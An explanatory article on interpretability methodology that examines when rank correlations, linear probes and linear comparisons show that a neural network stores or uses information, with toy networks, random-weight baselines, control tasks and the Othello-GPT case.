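# Rank correlation, linear probes and linear comparison as evidence about what a neural network stores and uses

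## What the three measures compute, and what storing and using information mean

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training on examples sets the constants in those steps, often billions of them, so no programmer writes down what a given step is for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out after training. Its results tend to be claims such as "this layer stores the grammatical number of the subject" or "this component drives the refusal". These claims often rest on one of three measurements: a rank correlation between a quantity inside the network and the network's output, the accuracy of a linear probe, or a linear comparison of activations.

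All three measures are easy to apply, since a researcher needs only recordings of the network's activity. It is less clear whether their results justify words like "stores" and "drives", and the answer depends a good deal on what those words mean.

### Activations, layers and pathways

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using constants learned in training (the weights), and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. It then passes the new list on. In symbols, x⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where x⁽⁰⁾ is the input and f⁽ˡ⁾ is the computation at layer l. An activation is the vector x⁽ˡ⁾ that the network computes at one layer for one input. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate activation for each token at each layer, so each activation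 also has a position in the text.

Each entry in the vector belongs to one unit, or neuron. A vector with 768 entries, a common size in small language models, is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space corresponds to a fixed weighted combination of units.

A pathway is any set of units, layers, attention links or directions through which one part of a network can influence a later part. Attention links are the connections through which the computation at one token uses activations at other tokens. A pathway makes influence possible, but the weights and the data determine whether that influence is more than negligible.

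### Present, linearly decodable, used, important

A language model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", not "is". A researcher suspects that a middle layer stores the fact that the subject is plural. The weakest version of this claim is that the information is present, meaning that some procedure, however complex, could determine from the layer's activation alone whether the subject was singular or plural. A stronger version is that the information is linearly decodable, meaning that a separately trained probe can recover it by comparing a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold.

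Neither version is about the verb that the model goes on to produce. The network uses the information if changing it inside the network, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. That change may be tiny, so showing that the information has a large effect also requires measuring the size of the change.

Some of these claims imply others. Information that is linearly decodable is present, information that has a large effect is used, and a pathway must hold information for the network to use it there. But neither linear decodability nor use implies the other.

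Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make the same main distinction in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, and they argue that papers on it often conflate two claims, which they call formation and use. They define a feature as linearly represented if there are weights W and constants b for which Wx + b predicts the feature with an average loss below a stated tolerance. By their definition, the network uses the representation if a specified intervention on it produces the corresponding change in the output. This sense of "use" is narrower than the ordinary one because it applies only to features that are already linearly represented.

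They also insist that either claim has a definite meaning only for one model, one location in that model, one feature and one dataset. In their example, GloVe, an early method for turning words into vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogy questions (such as whether "king" relates to "queen" as "man" does to "woman") and under 30% on a larger set.

### Why "present" says so little

Information theory puts a ceiling on what any activation can hold. Write S for the input sentence, X for the activations that the network computes from it, and Z for the property of interest, such as the part of speech of a given word. The mutual information I(Z; X) = H(Z) − H(Z | X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Z. Because the network computes X from S and nothing else, the data-processing inequality applies:

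I(Z; X) ≤ I(Z; S)

Processing can lose information about the property, but it cannot create any.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) takes this one step further for BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each word of a sentence in its context. It assumes that no two different sentences produce exactly the same activations. This assumption is mild, since there are countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, although it ignores the limited precision of real computers. If it holds, someone could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, and the inequality becomes an equality. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, as would anything else from which the sentence can be recovered, such as a photograph of it.

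We learn almost nothing from finding that information is present in this sense, because a researcher could have predicted the result before running the experiment. Finding that it is absent would be more informative, since a pathway with no information about a property cannot convey any. But absence is hard to show, because a trained reader q gives only a lower bound, I(Z; X) ≥ H(Z) − H_q(Z | X), where H_q is the reader's average log loss on held-out examples, and a better reader might always raise it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore concluded that anyone who wants to measure information should use the most powerful reader available, contrary to the usual preference for simple ones. They also accepted that we would learn about language from a perfect reader, but nothing about BERT.

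Their measurements show how far practice is from that ideal. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A reader trained on BERT's activations left 0.23 bits unexplained, and one trained on fastText, which gives each word a single vector whatever its context, left 0.39. BERT's advantage was 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. In six of the eleven languages tested, fastText did slightly better, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish. In theory, fastText cannot do better, because BERT's activations determine the word and the word determines its fastText vector. It did better here because the readers had finite training data and were worse at extracting the information from BERT.

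So even an experiment designed to measure the quantity of information partly measured how easy the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study ease of extraction, but left it to others to define. One crude definition is whether a linear reader can recover the information. A reasonable motive for this definition is that later layers also begin by taking weighted sums, so the next layer could immediately use a property that a weighted sum can recover, though it might not.

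### Rank correlation

A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items and gives a number from −1 (one ordering is the reverse of the other) to 1 (they are the same). In interpretability, the items might be inputs, ordered once by a unit's activation and once by the network's output. They might also be the words of one sentence, ordered once by attention weight and once by how much deleting each word changes the output.

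Spearman's rho works on the gaps between ranks. With n items, no ties, and dᵢ the difference between the two ranks of item i,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation applied to ranks instead of raw values. When values tie, the usual practice is to give each tied item the average of the ranks that the group occupies and then compute the Pearson correlation directly, as SOWISO's course text *Association and Correlation* describes.

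Kendall's tau counts pairs. A pair of items is concordant if both orderings place the same item higher and discordant if they disagree. With c concordant and d discordant pairs,

τ = (c − d) / (c + d).

When there are ties, the version in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric* keeps the numerator c − d but divides it by √(N − T) · √(N − U). Here N = n(n − 1)/2 is the total number of pairs, and T and U are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second orderings.

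Tau, unlike rho, converts directly to the share of pairs in the right order. Without ties, c + d = N, so this share is c/N = (τ + 1)/2. A tau of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0 means that half are, as expected by chance. Suppose five items have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one ordering and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in the other. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Two of the ten pairs are discordant, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The two coefficients differ on the same data, and neither is itself a percentage.

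Neither tau nor rho measures size. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, both stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of either variable, such as multiplying it by a millionth or taking its logarithm. This is an advantage when the units are arbitrary, but a serious limitation when the goal is to find out how strongly a pathway affects an output, since that depends on the size of the effect.

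### Linear probes and pairwise scores

A linear probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. The network is frozen, meaning that it does not change while the probe trains. The researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, saves the activations from one layer, fits the probe on some of them and scores it on the rest.

For a yes-or-no property the standard choice is a logistic probe,

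p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here w·x is the weighted sum of the activation's entries, and σ converts it to a probability p between 0 and 1. Training picks w and b to minimise the average log loss, which is especially high for confident mistakes. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples on which p falls on the correct side of one half. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it does not depend on the choice of threshold.

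For a numerical property z the probe is a linear regression, ẑ = w·x + b, and its usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²,

where z̄ is the mean of z. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the mean every time.

The term "linear comparison" covers two quite different procedures. One asks how alike two whole sets of activations are, say those of two layers or two networks; canonical correlation analysis (CCA), centred kernel alignment (CKA) and similarity matrices belong to this family. The other is a score for two options. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations for options i and j, the pairwise score

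σ(w·(xᵢ − xⱼ))

is the estimated probability that i ranks above j. Researchers fit w on pairs with known answers, for instance pairs of tasks of which a model chose one. Since w·(xᵢ − xⱼ) = w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ, the score exceeds one half exactly when option i lies further along the direction w. Fitting a pairwise score therefore amounts to finding one direction along which the options line up in the right order.

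The three measures are closely related. Each shows how well a weighted sum of recorded numbers predicts or orders something else. If a pairwise score gets 80% of all pairs right, Kendall's tau between w·x and the true order is 0.6. The AUC is the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, counting only pairs with one positive and one negative example.

A probe's score is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because a high score may reflect an easy task or a capable probe. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score depends on the network, the probe and the data used to train each. Researchers have compared such scores with those from always guessing the most common answer, from probes on simpler word vectors and from probes on randomised networks. They have also used human performance, or a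 separate model trained on the task from scratch, as upper reference points.

The larger problem in Belinkov's account is that the probe is disconnected from the network once the activations are recorded. The probe learns a new task from them, and the analysis no longer considers the network's own output. Early papers often overlooked this, and some took a good score to show how a network achieves its behaviour or a poor score to show that the information was missing.

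Belinkov cites an experiment that distinguishes storing information from using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which some property of the sentences never varied, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' activations. However, Lovering and colleagues found that the easier a property was to extract from a network, the more the network's predictions tended to agree with it, so a probe score is a reasonable hint about use, at least in their setting.

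### Recording and intervening

Statisticians distinguish associational quantities, which a researcher can compute by observing a system as it runs, from interventional quantities, which describe what happens when someone changes part of the system. For example, ice cream sales predict drownings, but banning ice cream would not prevent any.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to interpretability and argue that researchers should always state which kind of quantity they are after. Their running example is refusal, where a language model declines a request. Let h be an activation and y the model's decision to refuse or comply. The associational question is whether p(y | h) differs from p(y), meaning that knowing the activation helps to predict the decision. The interventional question is about p(y | do(h := h̃)), the distribution of y when the experimenter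 overwrites the activation with a value h̃ and lets the rest of the network run. Even a complete answer to the first question leaves the second open, because an earlier layer may affect both h and y by separate routes. They place counterfactual questions above both. These concern what would have happened on one particular run, and answering them requires further assumptions about what stays fixed.

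Three interventions do most of the work in practice.

- Ablation deletes a unit, direction or link during a run and measures the change in the output. Deleting can mean setting a value to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs.
- Patching replaces an activation with the one that the network computed for another input, and checks whether the output follows. If the activation from a sentence about one key goes into the run about several keys, does "are" become "is"?
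- Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations, x := x + αv, and measures how behaviour changes with the strength α.

The effect size is how much an intervention changes the output, not how well something predicts the output. It has a definite value only once the researcher has specified the intervention, the output to measure and the inputs to average over. For example, an ablation that barely changes a probability can still change the network's answer if the top two answers were almost equally likely.

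Researchers can also combine probes with interventions. In an experiment that Belinkov describes, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, then used the probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations. This made little difference to the model's performance on ordinary text but improved it on sentences written to test agreement between subject and verb. The improvement showed that the model used the information the probe had found, which the probe alone could not show.

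Papers do not always distinguish the two kinds of evidence in their wording. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the strength of each claim's wording with the strength of the method behind it. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. In 12.4% the gap was two levels, typically because the paper used the verb "encodes" to report a probing result.

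Those figures are rough. A language model did the first round of labelling, and when seven models labelled the same claims, their agreement on how strong the language was scored only 0.56, where 1 is perfect. The share falls to 47% if a dozen conventional phrases are treated as harmless. The study examines wording, so it does not show that half the findings are wrong. Many researchers who write "encodes" presumably mean "is decodable from".

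### A pathway with perfect scores and almost no effect

Two small networks, simple enough to check by hand, show how far the scores and the effects can part. In the first, the output is

y = x + 0.001x′,

where x is a single number and x′ is a copy of x that travels along a second pathway. Consider only that second pathway. Since x′ always equals x, the output is 1.001 times x′. Sorting inputs by x′ sorts them by y as well, so rho and tau are both 1. A regression probe on x′ predicts y with an R² of 1. A logistic probe for whether y is positive can reach 100% accuracy and an AUC of 1, and a pairwise score with any positive w puts every pair in the right order.

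Now delete the pathway. The output falls from 1.001x to x, a change of 0.1%. Deleting the first pathway instead removes the other 99.9%.

The first pathway gets the same perfect scores because x and x′ are the same numbers. A more sophisticated statistic would not help. If a researcher fits y = ax + bx′ to the recordings to measure each pathway's contribution, every choice of a and b that adds up to 1.001 fits perfectly, including a = 0 and b = 1.001, which attributes y entirely to x′. If the 0.001 in the network were replaced with zero, the second pathway would do nothing, but its scores would still be perfect.

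Real networks seldom contain exact copies, but they contain many near-copies. The same problem arises in a milder form wherever two pathways carry closely related information.

The example also shows why a report of an effect size has to name the intervention. For an input with x = 1, patching in x′ = −1 from another input moves the output from 1.001 to 0.999, or 0.2%, which is twice the effect of deletion. Steering by adding 1001 to x′ doubles the output, but if x stays between −1 and 1, no real input sends a value close to that size down the pathway. A researcher who reported only the doubling might still call the pathway powerful.

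### A pathway with blank scores and the whole effect

In the second network, a pathway carries two independent numbers, u and v, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The output is their product, y = uv, which is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they differ.

The rank correlations rho and tau between u and y are zero, because the output is +1 for half the inputs with u = +1 and for half of those with u = −1. By symmetry, they are also zero between v and y. These zeros reflect a real absence of information in each number taken alone. Separately, u and v each provide 0 bits about y, but together they provide the full 1 bit.

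A linear probe that receives both numbers does hardly better. The average of u is zero both for inputs with a positive output and for inputs with a negative output, and the same is true of v. No weight on either reduces the log loss, so a logistic probe ends up with w = 0 and b = 0 and predicts 50% for every input. A regression probe has an R² of 0. A pairwise score also fits zero weights, and no other w would correctly order more than half of the pairs with different outputs, counting each tie as half.

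The linear rule "predict +1 only if u + v is greater than 1" is an exception, because it is right on three of the four combinations, or 75%. Logistic training does not find this rule, because log loss penalizes the size of the error on the fourth combination and doesn't just count it. On the same data, a researcher who searched for the most accurate linear threshold would therefore report 75%, while one who fitted the usual linear probe would report chance.

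Deleting the pathway by setting u and v to zero makes the output 0 for every input. Patching also shows that the output depends on this pathway, because replacing u with its value from an input where u has the opposite sign flips the output every time. One layer of ordinary units can compute the product, since uv equals |u + v| − 1 for these values. The information becomes linearly decodable after one non-linear step, which the network performs after the point where the probe was applied.

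Averaging the signed effects of an intervention can also mislead in this network. Adding 1 to u changes the output by v, which is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. The signed changes average to zero, so a researcher may conclude that the direction does nothing, but the average absolute change is 1, as large as the output itself.

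## Probes that succeed on an untrained network: random BERT and random labels

Linear probes and correlations often give positive results on untrained networks, even though a method for detecting what a network has learned should find nothing in one that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a well-known embarrassment in neuroscience, in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported brain regions predictive of social emotions, because it tested thousands of small regions separately and some passed by chance.

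### Film reviews in a random BERT

Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, through a BERT model with random weights. They reduced each layer's activations to principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested whether each component correlated with sentiment. Some components in some layers did at p < 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time if the component and label were unrelated. A linear probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

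The correlations come from many tests with no correction for their number, and Méloux and colleagues do not expect them to remain significant after correction. If a researcher tests ten components in each of the standard BERT's 12 layers at the 5% level, about six of the 120 tests will be significant by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is significant, although it accounts for little more than 1% of the variance.

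The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here that lowers it to 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, and raises the required correlation to about 0.20. This is too strict when the tests overlap, as tests on neighbouring layers do. A permutation test allows for the overlap by shuffling the labels, rerunning all 120 tests, recording the largest correlation, and repeating this many times. A correlation in the real data counts as significant only if it exceeds the largest correlation from at least 95% of the shuffles.

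The salmon comparison fits only half of the demonstration, because a random BERT has plenty of information about its input sentence, while a dead fish has none about the pictures in front of it. The probe's success may therefore not be luck, and with enough sentences it could remain statistically significant after any correction.

### Why sentiment survives random weights

BERT starts by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. In a random BERT these vectors are random, but "terrible" gets the same one every time. Two random vectors with 768 entries are almost perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 0.04), so different words stay easy to tell apart. Later layers mix and distort the vectors, but each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so much of the original embedding remains.

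Suppose for simplicity that all of it does, and that the researcher averages the vectors of a sentence's n tokens, as Méloux and colleagues did for their probes. With e(tᵢ) for the embedding of token tᵢ, the probe computes

w·x = (1/n) Σ w·e(tᵢ).

The probe gives every word a score, w·e(t), and averages the scores, so it is in effect a list of positive and negative words. The random network only keeps the words distinct, and the probe learns from the labelled reviews which words are negative.

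Experiments support this explanation. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), probes for grammatical properties did about as well on two randomly initialised language models as on those models' embeddings alone. Word identity mattered most and word order hardly at all. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) similarly explains the results of a search for interpretable features in three recent language models. The average AUC was between 0.60 and 0.68 with random weights and between 0.76 and 0.84 after training. The paper attributes the random networks' excess over 0.5 to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random layers.

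Méloux and colleagues plot their probe accuracies without listing them, but Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) give figures for a similar experiment in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, random weights and trained a linear probe on its last layer to predict the human sentiment labels of 300 tweets. The probe classified 85.7% of those tweets correctly, but only 57.8% of 59 held-out tweets. With GPT-2's pretrained weights, the figures were 95.3% and 86.3%.

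The drop from 85.7% to 57.8% suggests that the probe memorised its training tweets. The probe has more weights than examples, so it can find word scores that fit most of those tweets, but the scores don't help with new words. In a trained network, "dreadful" and "terrible" tend to have similar vectors, so a probe trained on one can often classify the other.

A probe on a trained network can also succeed by recognising words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), a linear map recovered 93% of the input tokens from the last layer of a trained BERT.

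### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how well a probe can perform by memorising words. They trained probes on ELMo, a predecessor of BERT, to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in a standard collection of news text.

The control task assigns a random tag to each word type (a vocabulary entry, not a single occurrence), drawn in proportion to how often the real tags occur. For example, "cat" might count as an adverb in every sentence. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. This also works on held-out sentences, since most of their words occur in the training data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

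| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

In the first two rows, the larger probe is 0.1 points more accurate on real tags than the linear probe, but its selectivity is 21.5 points lower because it also gets 92.8% of meaningless tags right. Its 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%, though a researcher who looked only at accuracy would choose the larger probe. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the larger one has more than a million, so it can memorise far more. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity from 4.5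 to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, lowered selectivity slightly.

A larger probe is sometimes the better choice. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. Even after they tuned all the probes for selectivity, the most accurate one had two hidden layers and scored 92.8%. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 91.0%. Some of ELMo's information about sentence structure may not be linearly decodable.

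Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, because the control task is easier when word identity is easier to read from the activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's embedding layer got 93.7% of real tags and 96.3% of random tags right, for a selectivity of −2.6. The random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag also depends on context, which the embedding lacks, so the negative score does not show that the embeddings contain no grammatical information.

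*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same objection. Its method trains a prompt that gets the language model to produce the tags without a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper concludes that control accuracy does not depend only on the probe.

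Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the result still had 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is too strong, at least if it means that the network learned to encode the property.

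### What each baseline rules out

These baselines help to show whether information is there and where it came from, but not whether the network uses it.

| Baseline | Explanation that a clearly higher score rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | The architecture and the input are enough for this score | Whether the trained layers add information or just preserve the input better than random layers do |
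| A probe on the raw input, such as word embeddings or the output of a separate text encoder | The property was already this easy to read from the input | Whether untrained layers would do as well by mixing in context |
| A random label for each word type | Memorising words is enough for this score | Whether training contributed anything |
| Shuffled labels, with a correction for the number of tests | Luck | Every shortcut through the input |

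Giving each word type a random label is easily confused with giving each example a random label. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on the language model DeepSeek-R1 to predict its final answers to multiple-choice questions. A probe that uses attention to combine many tokens scored 87.98%, a linear probe 31.85%, and the attention probe with random labels 28.24%. The paper infers that its attention probe reads out information rather than computing the answer. That does not follow if each question had its own random label, because even a probe that could answer the questions could not guess random labels for new ones. Hewitt and Liang's control, which labels word types, exposes memorisation because the same words appear with the same random labels in both training and test data.

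Probes can use shortcuts other than words, and a good control matches the available shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. Patches from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they were using more than position.

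Random networks also differ from one another, so one is not enough. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, scores from two random initialisations of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. Méloux and colleagues recommend drawing B random networks and counting the number k that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is then

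p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs p ≤ 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 random networks.

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to pretrained BERT, using 1,000 review sentences and 100 random networks. Every layer predicted sentiment much better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The sentiment result is surprising because Vargas and colleagues found a 28.5-point gap between pretrained and random GPT-2. The two experiments used different models, texts and ways of summarising a sentence, so neither establishes how much training usually adds. A non-significant difference also doesn't show that the gain is zero, and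 BERT's advantage over the random networks was growing in its later layers.

### Measuring what training adds

Training sometimes adds almost nothing to a probe's score. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested a network that builds molecules. Probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and training raised no other property's score by more than 0.036. The paper sensibly does not treat its high scores as evidence of learned chemistry.

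Trained and untrained networks that score similarly when a probe has many labelled examples can score very differently when it has few. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed LSTMs, which read text word by word, for parts of speech. With all the labelled data, the probe scored 93.7% on an untrained LSTM and 97.0% on the best trained one. With 1% of the labels, the scores were 74.5% and 94.8%. Guessing each word's most common tag scored 81.8%, which was better than the untrained LSTM's result with 1% of the labels. Yet the untrained LSTM was better than every trained network at predicting neighbouring words. The likely explanation is that its probe was memorising combinations of words, which takes many examples, while the trained networks had made the part of speech itself easy to read.

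Méloux and colleagues also warn against concluding that a layer lacks part-of-speech information because a probe does no better on it than on a random network. Much of this information is in the embeddings and survives random layers. They write that the quantity of interest is how much better the probe does on the trained model than on the random one.

Voita and Titov show how to report probe accuracy against a random baseline. They kept ELMo's trained embeddings and randomised every weight above them, so their comparison isolates the training of the upper layers. Part-of-speech accuracy was 91.3% on the embeddings, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first trained layer. Context passed through random weights therefore added 4.4 points, and training added another 2.1, which removed about half of the remaining errors.

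Because accuracies bunch up near 100%, Voita and Titov prefer to measure description length, the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the "online" version, the sender transmits a small block of labels, both sides train a probe on it, and the probe's predictions compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If the first block has t₁ labels with K possible values, the total is

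L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation),

where the sum runs over all later labels and p comes from the latest probe. A property that a probe can learn from few examples gets a short code. The part-of-speech labels took 462 kilobits with the embeddings, 294 with the random layer and 192 with the trained one, so training saved 102 kilobits, about a third. The measure also makes sense of the embedding layer's negative selectivity. There, the random tags needed 302 kilobits and the real ones 173, even though the probe's final accuracy was higher on the random tags.

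A random network can be an easier baseline to beat than the embeddings it takes as input. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, on their names. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The random networks' scores varied so little that, by the final layers, a slight gain in R² put the trained network about 25 standard deviations above them. A report of the gain from training should therefore include the score on the embeddings and the mean and spread of scores across random networks, all measured with the same probe and labelled data.

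## Linear probes that fail although the information is there: Othello-GPT and a hidden feature

A linear probe can score poorly on information that a network holds and uses. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one guards against reading too much into a high probe score, but not against this error. The best-known example of such a failure is a small language model that learned the board game Othello.

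### Black, white or empty

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns a square, since the disc there may have changed colour several times.

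Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, with no rules or board. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a model trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

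To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer.

| Probe | Untrained network (% wrong) | Othello-GPT (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 25.4 | 1.7 |

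The linear result looks clearly negative, since training lowered the error by only about six points. The move list shows directly which squares are occupied, and a weighted sum can recover that. A probe that identified every occupied square but assigned colours at random would be wrong on half of the 53% that are occupied, or 26.5% of all squares, which is close to the untrained network's 26.7%. So the linear probe on the untrained network probably recovered almost nothing about colour, and the one on Othello-GPT only a little more.

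The nonlinear probe suggested that the activations encoded the colours, and an intervention showed that the model used them. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe reported a board with one square changed. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both missing legal moves and predicted illegal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

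### Mine or theirs

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tried different labels on the same model. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe got up to 99.6% of squares right. With the old labels, their best linear probe got 75.0% and the best nonlinear one 98.7%.

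The cause is an exclusive-or, a yes-or-no property that depends on whether two others agree. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs". Let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m · t.

This is the same product as in the toy network y = uv, which no weighted sum of u and v could recover. The turn changes after almost every move, so a disc that is "mine" is black in about half of all positions and white in the other half. A linear probe would have to reverse its weight on m every time the turn changed. The original labels should have worked too if the probe had been used only on positions with Black to move, because "black" and "mine" mean the same thing there.

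A move in Othello is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between the player's own, so a model that represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" can use one rule for both players. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that, at each turn, draw only on the current player's past moves, and others that draw only on the opponent's.

They then steered the model with the new directions. To change a disc's owner, they added the "mine" or "theirs" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without intervention and 0.12 with the earlier, more complicated method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without intervention. Editing only a few layers worked less well, perhaps because later layers could still get information about the original board from the unedited ones.

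Using black and white as the variable instead of "mine" and "theirs" would have spoiled this experiment as well. Turning a disc black means pushing the activations towards "mine" when Black is to move and towards "theirs" when White is to move. A single "black" direction, averaged over both cases, would mostly cancel out. A researcher who used it could find a low probe score and a weak steering effect, and mistake them for two independent signs that the model did not represent the board.

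A low linear score is therefore evidence only about one variable under one set of labels. Nanda and colleagues use the example of the force of gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. A unit whose activation equals the squared distance represents the square linearly but the distance itself nonlinearly. In their survey of the linear representation hypothesis, Lee and colleagues list other encodings that a probe for the obvious variable could miss, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. A linear probe for the day's number would have trouble where Sunday meets Monday, but two linear probes could recover the circle's two coordinates.

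### How much of a board the model has

A score of 99.6% still needs a baseline. Nanda and colleagues took theirs from an untrained network, which scored at most 37%. That is too low to be useful, since always guessing "empty" scores about 47%. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) built a more demanding baseline, a classifier that uses which player placed each disc and how long ago, but doesn't compute which discs have changed colour since. Only a probe that scores higher than this classifier gives evidence that the model keeps track of the flips.

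| Labels | Floor without flips (%) | Linear probe (%) | Nonlinear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80 | 74 | 89 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 81 | 99 | 98 |

The moves fully determine the board, so a perfect score is possible, and Garg reports how much of the gap between the floor and 100% each probe closes. With the old labels, the linear probe scores below the floor, so knowing who placed each disc is more than enough to explain its accuracy. With the new labels, it closes 92% of the gap, which is good evidence that the model computes the flips and stores the result linearly as "mine" and "theirs".

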